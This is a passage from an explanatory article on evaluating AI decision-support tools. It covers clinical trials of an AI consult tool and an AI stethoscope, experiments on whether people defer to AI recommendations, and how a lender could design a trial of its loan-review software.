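
| | With the tool | Without it |
|---|---|---|
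| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but after the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment matters because the two groups drew their patients from different mixes of clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of patients in the tool group and 9% in the other. Neither the raw nor the adjusted difference is statistically significant. The adjusted estimate corresponds to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

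The process measures improved again. Experts who read 2,000 sets of notes were more likely to judge the diagnosis and the treatment plan appropriate when the officer had the tool, with odds about 70% higher for each. Consultations were slightly longer with the tool, although the median was 11 minutes in both groups. The tool cost about $0.04 per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15. However, officers prescribed antibiotics correctly about as often in both groups.

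The trial's outcome measure may have been too coarse to detect any benefit. Michigan Public (2026) quotes a clinician named Njeri, who credits AI Consult with helping her catch a condition she would otherwise have missed in a child: "That child would have just gone home." A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. One case doesn't establish how often this happens, but the trial wouldn't have counted harm from a missed condition if it appeared only after 14 days. Failures were also rarer than the researchers had expected, so even a tool that halved them would have helped only one patient in a hundred. The trial rules out a large short-term benefit but can't distinguish a small one from none.

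Officers also ignored much good advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the AI's red alerts and judged about 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered the officer's response justified only 28% of the time. Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool, so its result is closer to what a clinic would get by just installing the software.

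The trial also began four days after the first study ended. If some officers in the comparison group had used the tool in the first study and learned from it, the trial would have underestimated the tool's effect.

### Tools that stay in the drawer

An AI tool can't help in cases where nobody uses it. In TRICORDER, a trial in 205 British general practices with over 1.5 million registered patients, doctors received a stethoscope with AI that detects heart failure, irregular heart rhythms and valve disease. National Herald's *AI-enabled stethoscopes may boost diagnosis of heart diseases* reports that practices with and without the device diagnosed heart failure at similar rates. (It gives 1,342 and 1,984 new cases, but the two numbers mean little without the number of patients in each group.)

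Doctors performed nearly 13,000 examinations with the stethoscope in a year. If about half the practices had one, each averaged two or three examinations a week. Many practices used it less as the year went on, citing the extra steps and poor links to their electronic records.

Among patients whom doctors did examine with the device, nearly twice as many were newly diagnosed with heart failure and three times as many with irregular heart rhythms. These figures don't come from the randomised comparison, because the researchers randomised practices and doctors then chose which patients to examine. The doctors presumably chose people who were short of breath or had other signs of heart disease, and who would have had more diagnoses with an ordinary stethoscope too.

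Suppose the device doubles detection, from 1% to 2% of the patients examined with it, and doctors use it on 2% of all patients. If the detection rate among the other patients is 1%, the overall rate rises from 1% to 1.02%, a difference too small for a trial of this size to detect. The device could therefore still be excellent even though the overall rates were similar. Those rates do show what a health service could expect if it sent stethoscopes to practices and did nothing more to encourage their use.

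Staff can also be right to disregard a tool. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers see a risk score when deciding whether to investigate a report. A technical fault had made the software show some wrong scores. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

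This is a useful counterexample to the laboratory studies in which people accept nearly everything the AI recommends. The hotline workers had experience and could draw on information besides the score, so they could notice when a score seemed wrong. But the study is observational, so cases with faulty data may have differed from the others in ways that made workers more careful. It also didn't measure whether children were safer when workers departed from the score.

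### The same mark under another name

A reviewer may accept a bad recommendation for reasons unrelated to AI, since people also defer to colleagues. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) separated deference to AI from deference to colleagues by changing only the name on the recommendation.

In one experiment, 1,339 Greek teachers saw a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The suggestion supposedly came from a colleague for half the teachers and from an AI grading system for the rest. A list next to the exercise showed which of the five answers were right. The suggested mark was too harsh in one version, where four answers were right and the fair mark was 8, and too lenient in the other, where only one was right and the fair mark was 2. The teachers then gave their own mark.

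| Suggested mark of 5 | Fair mark | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" | Average distance from the fair mark, "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

Teachers corrected the harsh mark less when they thought it came from an AI. The raw difference was 0.2 points. After adjusting for the teachers' subject, region and other characteristics, Goulas and colleagues estimate a difference of 0.3 points, or 22% (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50 points). The label made no significant difference with the lenient mark, but that estimate is imprecise, and the AI label could have moved teachers about 0.6 points closer to the fair mark or about 0.4 points further from it.

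Teachers who believed a colleague had set the harsh mark were already 1.4 points off. The AI label added only a small part of the total error, so training teachers to distrust AI would leave most of the error in place. However, the experiment had no group without a suggested mark, so it can't separate the error caused by anchoring on the 5 from the error these teachers would have made anyway.

The explanation for the asymmetry is weak. Goulas and colleagues propose that teachers read harshness as a sign of competence, and let the AI's harsh mark stand because they thought the AI was able and responsible. But teachers in the study rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both versions, and they gave those ratings only after choosing a mark. The effect appeared mainly among younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers, although the differences between groups are uncertain.

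Goulas and colleagues acknowledge that the list of right and wrong answers made the fair mark unusually easy to find. In ordinary marking, teachers might rely on the AI more because they are unsure, or less because they have to read the work closely. The study is still a good model for interface research because it changed only one feature of the screen and randomized who saw which version.

### How a bank could run its own trial

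Suppose the lender wants to know whether linking each debt figure to its source document improves its officers' decisions. As with the comparison table that Everett and colleagues tested, it needs to compare two groups of officers with the same model and training, only one of which sees the links.

The bank also needs scores for officers working without AI and for the model alone. Without the model's score, it can't tell synergy from augmentation. It can get that score with little extra work by running the software in the background for the unaided group and storing the recommendations without showing them to anyone, as Penda did.

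A trial should have the same share of wrong recommendations as real work. Suppose the link helps officers catch an extra 20% of wrong recommendations but also leads them to overturn an extra 2% of right ones. In a trial with 1,000 files where half the recommendations are wrong, the link would prevent 100 mistakes and cause 10. At the lender's actual error rate of 5%, it would prevent 10 mistakes and cause 19 in the same number of files, making decisions worse overall.

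A trial should also last long enough for people to get used to the tool. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with changes in people's behaviour over time. They distinguish four effects, which are easiest to see with invented accuracy figures for loan officers.

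| Officer's experience | On a file without the model | On a file with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Has never used the model | 80% | 86% |
| Has used it for three months | 77% | 83% |

- The *immediate effect* is the gain when an officer first gets the model: 86 − 80 = 6 points.
- The *habituation effect* is the change in her assisted work as she gets used to it: 83 − 86 = −3 points.
- The *global effect* is what the bank gains in the long run compared with never having the model: 83 − 80 = 3 points. It is always the sum of the first two.
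- The *skilling effect* is the change in her unaided work after she has used it: 77 − 80 = −3 points.

A one-day experiment would find only the immediate effect and promise the bank twice the benefit it will eventually get. So would a long trial that turned the model on and off at random from file to file. After three months, such a trial would compare 83% with 77% and report a gain of 6 points, because the officers' unaided work had deteriorated too. (This assumes that using the model on half the files changes officers as much as using it on all of them.)

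Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some people have the tool throughout, some never have it, and the rest start or stop using it at different times. Data from those who start late show the immediate effect, and data from those who stop show the skilling effect. Each comparison includes fewer people, so the estimates are less precise.

That is a problem for a lender with four officers. If it randomises officers, thousands of files don't make up for having so few people, because files from the same officer resemble one another. Let *ρ* be the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between officers. Then *m* files from one officer carry about as much information as

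*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent files. If *ρ* is 0.02, a thousand files from one officer count as about 48, and no number of files can count as more than 50. In the previous section, it took about 770 files per round to detect a difference between 80% and 74%. A trial that compared two groups of officers would need at least 16 officers in each to match that. The lender would have to run it together with other banks, or settle for letting each officer work both ways and accept the bias.

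Finally, the trial has to measure how long reviewing takes. Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026) reports on British universities and colleges that tried AI marking tools. According to the initial results, the tools may save academics no time in the long run if academics stay in charge of the marks. If the lender's officers take five minutes per file with the link and four without it, the group without the link should be allowed a fifth minute too. Otherwise, the lender may credit the link with an improvement that came from reading for longer. With the link, the team would also review 288 files a day instead of 360, so the result should include the errors in the 72 files left unreviewed.
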